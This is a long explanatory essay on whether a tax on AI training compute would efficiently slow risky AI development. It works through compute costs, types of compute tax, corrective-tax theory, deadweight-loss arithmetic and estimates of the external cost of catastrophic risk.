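# Is a tax on training compute an efficient way to slow risky AI development?

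## Training compute, and the argument for taxing it

A training compute tax is a charge on the computation a company uses to produce an AI model. The safety case for it resembles the case for a carbon tax, which makes coal more expensive so that power companies burn less of it. A training compute tax would make very powerful models more expensive to build, so companies would build them later, giving governments and safety researchers more time to prepare. Whether the tax would be an efficient way to gain that time depends largely on how developers make these models, what the computation costs them, and what the tax covers.

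### How developers make a frontier model

"Compute" is the industry's word for computation. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest existing capability, start with pretraining. A neural network, which is a very large array of adjustable numbers, predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and the training program adjusts the numbers after each batch to improve the predictions. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a program or another model can score, such as writing code that must pass a test, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Training compute is the computation used in these stages. Running the finished model to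 answer questions or carry out jobs is called inference, and it needs chips for as long as customers use the model.

A developer also pays for a great deal of computation that never ends up in a product. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists trial runs at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (text that existing models write for new ones to learn from) and models the company never releases. R&D compute includes all of this plus the final runs, which account for less than half of the spending. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the analysis, put OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, and it has committed about $50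 billion to compute for 2026.

### From FLOP to dollars

The largest training run of known size, when Epoch AI listed it in mid-2026, was the one for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Denain and Wu turn a figure like this into money with one formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The term in brackets is the amount of computation one chip actually does in an hour. Nvidia's H100, for some years the standard chip for training, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they reach only a fraction of their peak speed, called utilisation. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. At 35 percent, an H100 does about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A run the size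 of Grok 4's would need about 400 million chip-hours, or twelve weeks on 200,000 chips.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, gives a rental price of $2.82 an hour for an H100 in January 2026. At that price the run costs about $1.1 billion, or $2.6 billion with utilisation of 15 percent. Prices are nearly as uncertain as utilisation. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand list price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in November 2026, which raises the first estimate to $1.6 billion.

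OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, its largest training run up to then, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* adds that the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. SemiAnalysis puts the price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $3.68 an hour, so 100,000 of them would cost about $265 million for thirty days. At Sarı's on-demand list price of $7.99 an hour, they would cost $575 million. Neither index shows what OpenAI pays under its own contracts.

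Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, while AI chips' performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023.

### The vocabulary of a tax

Suppose a government charged developers one dollar for every 10¹⁸ FLOP of training. The tax base is what is taxed, here FLOP, and the rate is the amount charged per unit of the base, here one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Grok 4's developer would have owed $500 million on a run that cost $1.1 billion, an increase of about 44 percent. A threshold exempts compute below a set amount. If the first 10²⁶ FLOP were free, the developer would have owed $400 million, and a university laboratory training a small model would owe nothing.

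That dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP is a per-unit tax. A percentage tax would instead take a share of what the developer spends, say 44 cents on each dollar. The two would be equal when the law takes effect, but if the price of computation falls in step with the improvement in chips, the fixed dollar that adds 44 percent to the cost this year will add about 66 percent next year, while the percentage tax will still add 44. The per-unit tax also adds a smaller percentage to the cost of reinforcement learning than to that of pretraining. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts. At a utilisation of 10 percent, 10¹⁸ FLOP cost nearly $8, so the extra dollar adds only 13 percent. A tax on FLOP would therefore give developers a reason to shift work from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

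An external cost is harm, or risk of harm, that an activity imposes on people who are not compensated for it. If thieves use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the loss. A corrective tax makes the payer face such a cost. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) explains that the tax rate should ideally match the extra harm done by one more unit of the activity. How much the tax reduces the activity depends on elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity for a one percent change in its price. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent rise in the price of compute reduces the quantity bought by about 5 percent.

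### Five charges under one name

People use "compute tax" for at least five different charges, and an argument for one is often no argument for another.

| Charge on | Who gets the bill | What becomes dearer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Owners of data centres | Training, inference and every other use of the chips |
| Data-centre electricity | Operators of data centres | The same, and ordinary web services too |
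| Training FLOP | Developers | The runs that produce models |
| All R&D compute | Developers | Those runs, plus experiments, failed runs and synthetic data |
| Tokens sold | Sellers or buyers of AI services | The use of finished models |

(Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and the unit in which companies usually sell its work.)

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) follows Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood in separating proposals to tax the stock of chips and data centres from proposals to tax the flow of tokens and services they produce. Training FLOP fit neither group well, because they are operations a developer runs on chips before it has anything to sell.

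These taxes would differ greatly in how well they slow risky development. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so a tax on chips would reach them through cloud companies' prices, and it would fall on a hospital's scheduling software as well as on frontier training runs. A tax on electricity would barely affect training. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that energy makes up 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model, so even a 50 percent tax on power would raise that cost by only 1 to 3 percent. A tax on training FLOP would apply directly to training runs but leave experiments untaxed. Taxing all R&D compute would cover experiments too, but the tax authority would have to check many more records.

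### From robots to training runs and back to jobs

The idea began with proposals to tax robots that replace workers. In 2017 Bill Gates proposed such a tax to make up for the taxes that displaced workers no longer paid. Faivre and Cen recount that economists then asked whether tax systems already favoured machines over people, and whether anyone could define a robot well enough to tax it. South Korea's policy, which commentators called the first robot tax, concerned a tax credit for investment in automation and did not tax robots themselves.

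Safety entered the discussion in 2023. Brian Slesinsky had suggested a small tax on API calls, the requests that other software sends to a language model, to discourage people from leaving models running unattended. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that everyday use carries little risk, and that a fixed charge per call would encourage companies to train the most powerful models possible, because the tax would be a smaller share of what each call was worth. He wanted to tax training runs instead, at a rate that rose faster than their size. He thought this would also be easier to enforce, because large runs are easier to find than scattered uses, and an inspector who finds a model in use can ask whether its maker paid the tax. He also considered a tax on chips, which would give the government a record of where they are.

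Other proposals of the time would have taxed training data. One based the tax on the size of the data set multiplied by the number of model parameters, with an exemption for small projects. At a rate that charged a billion dollars for a large language model of the day, the tax on a small program for spotting skin cancer in photographs would have been 73 cents. Pretraining compute grows roughly with data size times parameter count, so this was close to a tax on training FLOP.

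By 2026 the debate was much larger and had mostly returned to jobs and revenue. Korinek told the Wall Street Journal in May that the compute tax had become "much more mainstream in the last three months", according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* divides supporters into people who hope to slow job losses and people who want a new source of revenue. Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is in the first group. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes him calling the tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". His reasoning, which doesn't assume that AI is dangerous, is that if computation costs more, fewer firms will find it worthwhile to replace employees with programs, and those that do will replace them later.

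Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, wants to tax AI both to slow it and to raise money. In *Tax the Bots*, he starts from the rule that governments tax what they want less of, and argues that America should therefore tax AI instead of work and put the proceeds towards a basic income. He cites a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a "token tax" of 3 percent of revenue. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, made a similar case in The American Prospect for an AI tax to slow layoffs and pay for a jobs programme. Bayesian Investor (2026) grants that a compute tax is inefficient and wants it only for a few years, in case a sudden fall in wages leaves the government unable to pay its debts, with slower adoption of robots as "a minor bonus".

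Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, told the Journal that more expensive computing would also hold back drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and that heavy taxation could drive AI development out of the United States. Korinek and Lockwood, writing for Brookings, also objected to the tax, comparing it to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes four objections in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*. First, ITIF argues that the tax would slow productivity growth, which official projections already put at only 1.4 percent a year to 2035. Second, it would send investment to places like Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without slowing AI worldwide. Third, it would do little to protect the tax base, because labour's share of income, now about 57 percent, would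 have to drop by five percentage points in a single year before revenue fell. Fourth, it would guard against mass unemployment, which ITIF thinks very unlikely because at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation.

Much of this criticism does not apply to a tax aimed at safety. Such a tax could succeed even if it raised almost no revenue and saved no jobs, so the points about the tax base and unemployment are irrelevant. Restrepo's point about useful applications is also weaker, because a threshold would exempt most programs that forecast the weather or detect fraud, though not those that depend on a frontier model. Relocation is still a problem, because the tax would not improve safety if developers trained the same models in Abu Dhabi instead.

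The two purposes also call for different tax bases. A trained model displaces no workers until firms run it, so a tax meant to slow rapid automation should fall on inference. If the danger is that ever more capable models exist, the tax should fall on training, and a tax on inference would discourage training only indirectly, by making the next model less profitable.

No government is known to tax training compute directly. *34 Ways to Tax AI*, by Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2026), is the fullest inventory for the United States. It lists taxes that local, state or federal authorities have enacted, proposed or could adopt, including charges on data-centre electricity, chip imports, cloud computing, tokens and layoffs, but not a charge on training FLOP. The nearest thing in force may be in Virginia, where lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American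 tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the external costs of AI, but the designs they work out in most detail deal with lost payroll taxes and the burdens that data centres place on their neighbours. Since no one is known to have tried a training compute tax for safety, the evidence on it has to come from economic theory, taxes on other things, and what developers are known to do.

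### The argument in five premises

The claim that such a tax is an efficient way to slow risky AI development rests on five premises.

1. Training frontier models imposes costs on other people that developers do not pay.
2. Compute tracks those costs, so that a run using more of it is, as a rule, a more dangerous run.
3. A higher price for compute cuts training by enough to matter.
4. Substitution and relocation do not undo the cut.
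5. No other tool buys the same delay more cheaply.

The argument depends on all of its premises. If developers already bore all the costs of what they build, the tax would only make useful AI systems scarcer. If they don't bear all the costs, but compute is a poor measure of danger, the tax will burden harmless projects and miss risky ones.

According to Epoch AI, frontier training compute doubles every 5.2 months. A tax that halved the compute used in every training run but didn't change the growth rate would therefore delay the largest runs by about five months. It would delay dangerous abilities by as much only if developers found no other way to reach them, and they have several: better algorithms, heavier use of inference, a data centre abroad, or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one for a fraction of what the stronger one cost.

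Only the last premise is about efficiency. A tax could delay dangerous systems by a year and still be inefficient if a legal limit on the largest training runs, or a rule that made developers pay for the harm they cause, would have achieved the same delay with less loss to everyone else.

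## When taxing an input makes an economy better or worse off

Economists call a tax efficient in two senses, and people who argue about compute taxes often have different ones in mind. A tax can be efficient because it destroys little value for the money it raises, or because it reduces a harm at the least possible cost. A tax on bare land is efficient in the first sense because owners can't avoid it by making less land, but for the same reason it would be useless for reducing the amount of land. If a compute tax leads companies to train fewer large models, someone who only wanted the revenue will see that reduction as waste, while someone who feared the models will see it as the benefit.

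### What the tax destroys

Deadweight loss is the value lost because a tax stops exchanges that would have benefited both sides. Suppose developers spend $100 billion a year on compute, the elasticity is 1, and sellers leave their own prices unchanged. A 20 percent tax then reduces purchases by 20 percent. On the $80 billion of compute they still buy, developers pay $16 billion in tax. That money is not lost, since the government has it and can spend it or hand it back. The loss lies in the $20 billion of compute that developers no longer buy. Some of it was worth barely more to them than it cost, and some was worth nearly 20 cents more on each dollar. The average is about 10 cents, so the loss is about $2 billion. With S for spending, ε for elasticity and t for the tax rate,

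deadweight loss ≈ ½εt²S

At 40 percent the loss is $8 billion. Doubling the rate quadruples the loss because the tax stops twice as many purchases and the average value lost on each one, net of its cost, also doubles. Revenue rises only from $16 billion to $24 billion, so raising the extra $8 billion costs the economy another $6 billion in lost value, compared with $2 billion for the first $16 billion. (These figures assume that demand is a straight line. If the elasticity stayed at 1 at every price, the losses at 20 and 40 percent would be about $1.6 billion and $5.1 billion.) Albrecht relies on this arithmetic when he objects that a narrow base like compute would need very high rates to raise serious money.

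### Why inputs should usually go untaxed

Economists have another reason to dislike a tax on compute, which is that compute is an input, something a company uses to make something else. Suppose a drug company can screen a set of molecules with $100 of compute or $110 of laboratory work. A 20 percent tax raises the price of the compute to $120, so the company chooses the laboratory. The government collects nothing, and the economy uses $110 of resources on a job that could have taken $100. This is a loss of production efficiency, meaning that the economy could now make more of one thing without making less of another. A tax on the finished drug would raise money without giving the company a reason to choose the more expensive method.

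In 1971 Diamond and Mirrlees, in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, proved that this reasoning holds much more widely than economists had expected. Governments can't raise money or redistribute income without distorting some choices, such as what people buy and how much they work. Under certain conditions, the best available tax system still leaves production undistorted, so a government can't improve on it by distorting production to offset the other distortions.

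They argue that if an economy produces less than it could, its taxes can be improved. The government could slightly lower the price of something that households buy and none of them sell, such as electricity, and the economy could meet the extra demand. Some people would be better off and nobody worse off, so the original taxes were not the best possible. Taxes on inputs make the economy produce less than it could, so the best tax system does not include them.

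This conclusion depends on four conditions. Private companies must be price-takers, meaning they are too small to influence the prices they face. Either they must have constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), so that competition leaves no pure profit, or the government must take all the pure profit. The government must be able to tax every kind of sale to consumers at whatever rate it chooses. Finally, producers must not harm consumers except through the prices they charge.

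Frontier AI fits these conditions badly. A developer pays for a training run once and can then serve a thousand customers or a hundred million, so its average cost falls as it serves more of them. There are also few developers, and few suppliers of the chips they use. The theorem therefore can't settle whether a compute tax would be good. That depends on the size and direction of each departure from the theorem's conditions, which need to be examined separately.

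### The theorem applied to compute

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, apply the theorem to proposed AI taxes. They class compute as reproducible capital, meaning equipment that companies can make more of if it pays well enough. They do not object to taxing compute that households use for their own purposes, since that is a tax on consumption. When companies use compute in production, taxing its normal return (the return an investor needs to make the investment worthwhile) is an inefficient way to raise money because it discourages investment.

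They change their view for a distant future in which AI systems own most capital and spend the proceeds on their own ends. Taxes on wages and consumer spending would miss most of that economy, so a government would have to tax the capital itself. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. Even so, they recommend that compute taxes exempt AI development, the activity a safety tax would target.

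Albrecht draws a harsher conclusion from the same theorem. He warns that a tax on the chips that train a model would raise the cost of every product that uses the model, and he compares it to tariffs on car parts, which compound at each stage of production. He concedes that the effect may be milder for compute. In fact, a tax that the government collects only once need not compound at all. If compute makes up 5 percent of the cost of a drug, a 20 percent tax on compute adds 1 percent to that cost. The increase would be larger only if the government taxed the compute again at a later stage, or if each company in the supply chain added a percentage markup.

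His second objection is that data centres and training clusters are capital, and a well-known result due to Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd is that governments should not tax capital in the long run. A tax on the return to saving makes later spending more expensive relative to spending now, and the gap widens with time. At 5 percent interest, $100 grows to $432 in thirty years. If a tax takes two-fifths of the interest, it grows to only $243. Korinek and Lockwood show that, in their model, a government could replace such a tax with a higher tax on consumption and leave nobody worse off, provided, among other conditions, that nobody faces borrowing limits.

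Not all economists accept this as practical advice. Korinek and Lockwood note that Diamond himself, writing with Emmanuel Saez in 2011, recommended taxing income from capital. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that governments routinely tax dividends, interest and corporate profits. He suggests such taxes help people see the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that may outweigh the lost investment. But this argument is about how to fund government and share the cost. It would matter to a safety tax only if the harm from training were small.

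### When the input does harm

Diamond and Mirrlees's proof depends on being able to lower a price and make someone better off without hurting anyone else. If power stations poison their neighbours, cheaper electricity may hurt people who aren't party to the sale, so the proof fails. Diamond and Mirrlees expected their result to hold when consumers harm one another, though they had not worked that case out in detail. A dangerous model is like the polluting power station because the developer makes the decision and the public bears the risk.

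Suppose now that every $100 of compute the drug company uses imposes $20 of harm on people outside the company. Screening the molecules by computer then has a true cost of $120, so the laboratory, at $110, is the cheaper method. Without a tax, the company still picks the computer, and the economy wastes $10. A 20 percent tax makes the company switch to the laboratory, which saves the economy that $10. The same tax caused the same switch in the earlier example, but it wasted money there because compute harmed no one outside the company.

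Agnar Sandmo worked out in 1975 how a government should combine raising money with reducing harm. Sandmo (2003), in *Environmental Taxation and Revenue for Development*, restates the answer, which is to choose taxes for revenue as usual and then add a corrective element to the taxes on the goods that cause the harm. Other goods should not carry this element, even if people use them alongside the harmful one. A safety tax on training compute would therefore give no reason to tax office computers or the electricity that runs them. *A Note on Optimal Taxation in the Presence of Externalities* extends the result to most of the models that tax theorists use. Whatever other taxes a government has, the best taxes equal the corrective tax plus the taxes it would choose in a related problem without the harm. The proof requires that the government can tax the harm directly.

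Sandmo's 1975 analysis dealt with goods that people consume, like petrol for a family car, but most compute is not a consumer good. Calthrop's *On green production taxes* (2003) models goods such as fuel and road space, which companies use as inputs and households also use directly. When the input does no harm and other taxes are at their best levels, the right tax on it is zero, as Diamond and Mirrlees found. When it does harm, the right tax reflects the marginal external cost, which is the harm done by one more unit. Like Diamond and Mirrlees's model, Calthrop's assumes constant returns and perfect competition, so it fits AI no better in those respects, but it shows that their theorem is compatible with a corrective tax.

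Calthrop also gives a rule for deciding whether to raise such a tax when the rest of the tax system is imperfect. An increase makes society better off if the current rate is below the marginal external cost, properly measured, and the government uses the money to reduce whichever consumption tax does the most damage per dollar raised. Each tax must also bring in more revenue when its rate goes up. Training FLOP is currently untaxed, so any appreciable harm would satisfy the first condition.

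Korinek and Lockwood do not dispute any of this. In their first footnote, they set aside taxes that steer behaviour or make developers face the harm they cause, and give existential risk as an example, so their argument against taxing inputs does not cover a safety tax. Elsewhere they say that taxes on harmful activities can increase efficiency but raise limited revenue. They also describe a separate exception from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Where compensating displaced workers is costly, a government may do well to give up some production efficiency and tax technologies that replace labour.

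A corrective tax still has to fall on the right thing. Plott, in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, considers a factory whose smoke harms a nearby business. Earlier writers would have taxed the factory's output, which Plott calls fundamentally incorrect except under rather restrictive conditions, because the damage comes from the smoke. In AI, the danger corresponds to the smoke, but nobody can measure it directly. Taxing the sale of AI services resembles taxing the factory's product, while taxing training compute is more like taxing its coal.

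It matters whether a tax falls on coal or on smoke, because a factory can burn coal more cleanly. Eskeland's *Externalities and production efficiency* accounts for this: polluters can do less of an activity or make it cleaner, and a good policy encourages both. A tax on compute only encourages developers to use less of it. A developer that guards its models against theft and tests them thoroughly owes as much per FLOP as one that does neither. If the tax also covers compute used for testing, the careful developer owes more.

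### How high the tax should be

Let e be the external cost of one dollar's worth of compute, so that e = 0.2 means 20 cents of harm to other people. A tax at rate t removes εtS of compute and avoids eεtS of harm. Subtracting the deadweight loss leaves

net gain = εS(et − t²/2)

The gain is largest when t = e. At that rate a developer goes ahead with a run only if it is worth at least what the developer spends plus the harm to everyone else. With $100 billion of spending, an elasticity of 1 and e = 0.2, the best rate is 20 percent. It avoids $4 billion of harm and causes $2 billion of deadweight loss, for a net gain of $2 billion. At 40 percent the tax avoids $8 billion of harm and causes $8 billion of deadweight loss, so the country is no better off than with no tax, and at higher rates it is worse off.

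The best tax rate doesn't depend on the elasticity, so a government that doesn't know how strongly developers will respond can still set the right tax if it knows e, though it can't predict how much good the tax will do. An elasticity of 0.1 would shrink the net gain to $200 million. The rate also doesn't have to be exact, since a tax at any rate below 2e is better than none. A 20 percent tax is worth having as long as a dollar of compute does more than 10 cents of harm. Estimating e is much harder than estimating S.

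The example assumes that every dollar of compute does equal harm. Suppose instead that half the spending does 40 cents of harm per dollar and the other half does none. The average is still 20 cents, and a 20 percent tax on everything still gains $2 billion. A 40 percent tax on the harmful half alone gains $4 billion, because it reduces harmful work by more and leaves harmless work untaxed. If large training runs are the harmful ones, this is the economic case for taxing only runs above a size threshold.

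Albrecht's third objection concerns the sign of e. He points out that an activity with external benefits deserves a subsidy. Chip makers learn by making chips, so later buyers get cheaper ones. AI may also be a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, whose users invent things that its makers never get paid for. He is not confident about the size of these benefits, and he suspects that Nvidia keeps to itself much of what it learns. He concludes only that the case for a tax is "not obvious", and that people could use external effects to justify anything they like.

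That is a fair warning, but it applies equally to assuming that e is zero. In the formula, e is harm minus benefit, so if a dollar of training does 30 cents of harm and 10 cents of good to outsiders, the best tax is 20 percent. Chip makers would also learn from every chip they sell, however it is used, so a tax confined to the largest training runs would prevent only part of that learning. A government that valued the learning highly could subsidise chips and still tax dangerous runs.

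Economists disagree about one further adjustment, which accounts for other taxes that already discourage people from working. A corrective tax discourages them further by raising prices, so their wages buy less. Calthrop's formula therefore divides the external cost by the cost to society of raising one more dollar through other taxes. If that cost is $1.25, a harm of 20 cents per dollar spent on the input implies a tax of 16 percent. Jacobs and de Mooij (2015) trace the adjustment to Sandmo but reject it because it comes from models that assume all taxpayers are alike. The dispute matters little here, because the difference between 20 and 16 percent is small compared with the uncertainty about e.

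### When sellers already charge too much

Market power can call for a larger reduction in the tax. In 1969 the economist James Buchanan showed that a corrective tax can leave society worse off when the polluter is a monopolist. A monopolist raises its price by selling less than competing companies would. If the product is harmful, sales are therefore already some of the way down to the level a corrective tax would aim for, and adding the full tax may reduce them too far.

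Suppose that, in the example, 15 cents of every dollar developers spend on compute is the supplier's markup over cost, and that the supplier keeps the same markup after the tax. Each dollar of compute that developers forgo because of the tax then costs society those 15 cents as well, so the best tax falls to e minus the markup, or 5 percent. If the markup were 25 cents, the best policy would be a small subsidy, even though the compute does harm. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, likewise find that a corrective tax on a monopolist may still be useful if the distortion from market power is small.

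Buchanan's point applies most directly to the suppliers of chips and cloud computing, whose markups make training more expensive, and less clearly to market power among developers. A developer that expects to dominate the market for a new model may charge its customers too much, but the expected profit also encourages it to train the model sooner and on a larger scale. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a government could tax the monopoly profits of chip makers without discouraging production. Such a tax would be a good way to raise money, but it would not slow training because it would leave the price of compute unchanged.

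### Slowing training or raising money

Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on compute or tokens that sharply reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. They don't extend this to a tax on windfall profits, which they expect would not discourage the use of AI. The table shows the tradeoff between slowing AI and raising money for a 20 percent tax on $100 billion of compute, with 20 cents of harm per dollar, no markup, and three different elasticities.

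| Elasticity | Fall in compute bought | Revenue | Deadweight loss | Harm avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | $19 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 1 | 20% | $16 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 2 | 40% | $12 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion |

A finance minister would prefer the first row and a safety regulator the last. The tax does the most good in the last row, but deadweight loss is also highest there, so a critic who looked only at deadweight loss would judge that case the worst.

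Gordon and Patel add that the base of a compute tax will shrink as training becomes more efficient. If a better method halves the FLOP needed for a given model, a tax on FLOP collects half as much from that model, which may be just as dangerous as before. This reduces the treasury's revenue and also weakens the tax as a safety measure, even though the law hasn't changed.

The tax rate that raises the most money also has no particular connection with the rate that does the most good. With an elasticity of 1, revenue peaks at $25 billion when the tax is 50 percent. If the harm is 20 cents per dollar, that tax leaves the country $2.5 billion worse off than no tax at all. If the harm is 80 cents, the best rate is 80 percent, which raises $16 billion. A government that chose the 50 percent rate to raise another $9 billion would then tax dangerous training too lightly.

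## The cost a training run imposes on other people

The calculations so far assumed we know e, the harm that a dollar's worth of compute does to outsiders. For petrol, economists can start estimating that number from pollution readings and accident records. No such records exist for frontier training, because the harms that worry people most have never happened.

### Losses a developer does and does not bear

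A developer loses money when its AI system fails the people who pay for it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) includes this effect in its model of the industry. Buyers who expect a system to manipulate them will pay less for it, so the developer shares the loss. The developer avoids that loss if buyers don't notice the manipulation.

Most victims of catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen, will have had no dealings with the company that trained the model. Their families could sue, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, and insurance may not cover the rest. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate liability policies.

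If people lost control of a powerful AI system, the developer's staff and shareholders would suffer along with everyone else, so they have some reason to be careful, but a weak one. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone costs each person $10. That adds up to $100,000 for a company with 10,000 employees and owners, and $80 billion for the world. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should still accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should.

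A training run can also do harm by pushing rivals to skip tests to catch up, which puts the public at risk. Ordinary competition hurts rivals too, but it does not call for a corrective tax, because customers gain much of what the losing company loses. Even if courts made every developer pay for its own accidents, the company that set the pace would not pay for an accident caused by a rival that rushed to catch up.

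Developers therefore leave some costs to others, as the first premise requires. Most of those costs arise only after training, when someone steals, releases or uses the model.

### From a probability to a tax rate

The external cost of a run that might kill everyone is

external cost = probability × number of people × value of a life

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they weigh safety rules. At that figure, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and the right tax on a training run is that amount multiplied by the probability that the run kills everyone.

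| Chance that the run kills everyone | External cost | Tax on a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $80 billion | 8,000% |
| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion | 800% |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | 80% |
| 1 in a billion | $80 million | 8% |

The tax in the earlier example, $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, would have cost Grok 4's developer $500 million. That would be the right tax if Grok 4's training run had about a six in a billion chance of ending humanity.

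Other parts of the calculation are also debatable. People in poor countries can't pay as much to avoid danger as Americans can, so the average value of a life worldwide might be closer to $1 million, which would divide every rate in the table by ten. Counting future generations, or disasters that kill only millions, would raise the rates. But the probability matters most, because informed people disagree about it by factors of thousands.

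In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction over the next decade or so. That is lower than the median answers in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which were 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. If a 1 percent risk is spread evenly over 1,000 frontier runs, each run carries a risk of one in 100,000, and the right tax on a $1 billion run is 80,000 percent. A tax of 8 percent would be right only if all 1,000 runs together carried a risk of one in a million. Taxes between 1 and 100 percent correspond to a total risk between about one in 8 million and one in 80,000. I doubt many people on either side of the debate think the risk is in that range.

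It is more useful to start with a tax and work out how much risk would justify it. As the previous section showed, a tax does some good as long as it is less than twice the external cost. A 20 percent tax on a $1 billion run therefore does some good if the run's expected harm is more than $100 million, which takes a risk of just over one in a billion. A legislator can support such a tax without deciding whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten million. Doubts about the pessimists' estimates don't justify ignoring them, either. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the risk is one in a million, and a 99 percent chance that it is zero, should act as if it were one in 100 million, which implies a tax of 80 percent.

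That reasoning would justify taxing almost anything that somebody thinks has a tiny chance of causing an apocalypse. It also counts only harm, although a run that might kill everyone might also help to cure cancer. The tax in the first row of the table would in effect ban such runs, because nobody would pay $80 billion to carry out a $1 billion run. A government that believed the figures in that row might do better to ban the runs openly.

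### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) also asks how much risk a society should accept for the sake of growth. He imagines that AI raises living standards by 10 percent a year but carries a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life at about six times an average American's annual consumption. On these assumptions, a 1 percent risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 percent, the equivalent loss rises to 12 percent and society should stop at once.

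How long society should continue at a 1 percent risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, because people have more to lose by dying as they grow richer. Under a common assumption called logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. In that case society should use the AI for 40 years, after which consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, at an accumulated risk of 4 percent. Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent figures "completely made up". Raising the risk from 1 to 2 percent reduces the 40 years to none, and experts disagree about the risk by far more than that.

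Everyone in this model shares the gains and the danger equally, so the model has no external cost and no tax. It describes what a society would choose if it took all the benefits and dangers into account. A corrective tax would try to get developers to make the same choice.

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and works out how much to spend on making it safer. His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP, or about $13,400 per American, each year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little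 to reduce it. None of these figures gives any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

By these standards, a compute tax looks cheap. The 20 percent tax in the previous section's example had a deadweight loss of $2 billion a year. If 8 billion lives are valued at $10 million each, the tax would offset that loss if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 40 million. But deadweight loss doesn't include what people other than developers and chip makers lose when useful AI arrives later. Jones says little about taxes. He thinks AI laboratories impose "huge externalities", and he ends by asking, without answering, whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research.

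### Taxing harm that is uncertain or permanent

A government might learn more about the danger by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that each sector of the economy can adopt and that may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors can't go back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. Companies adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

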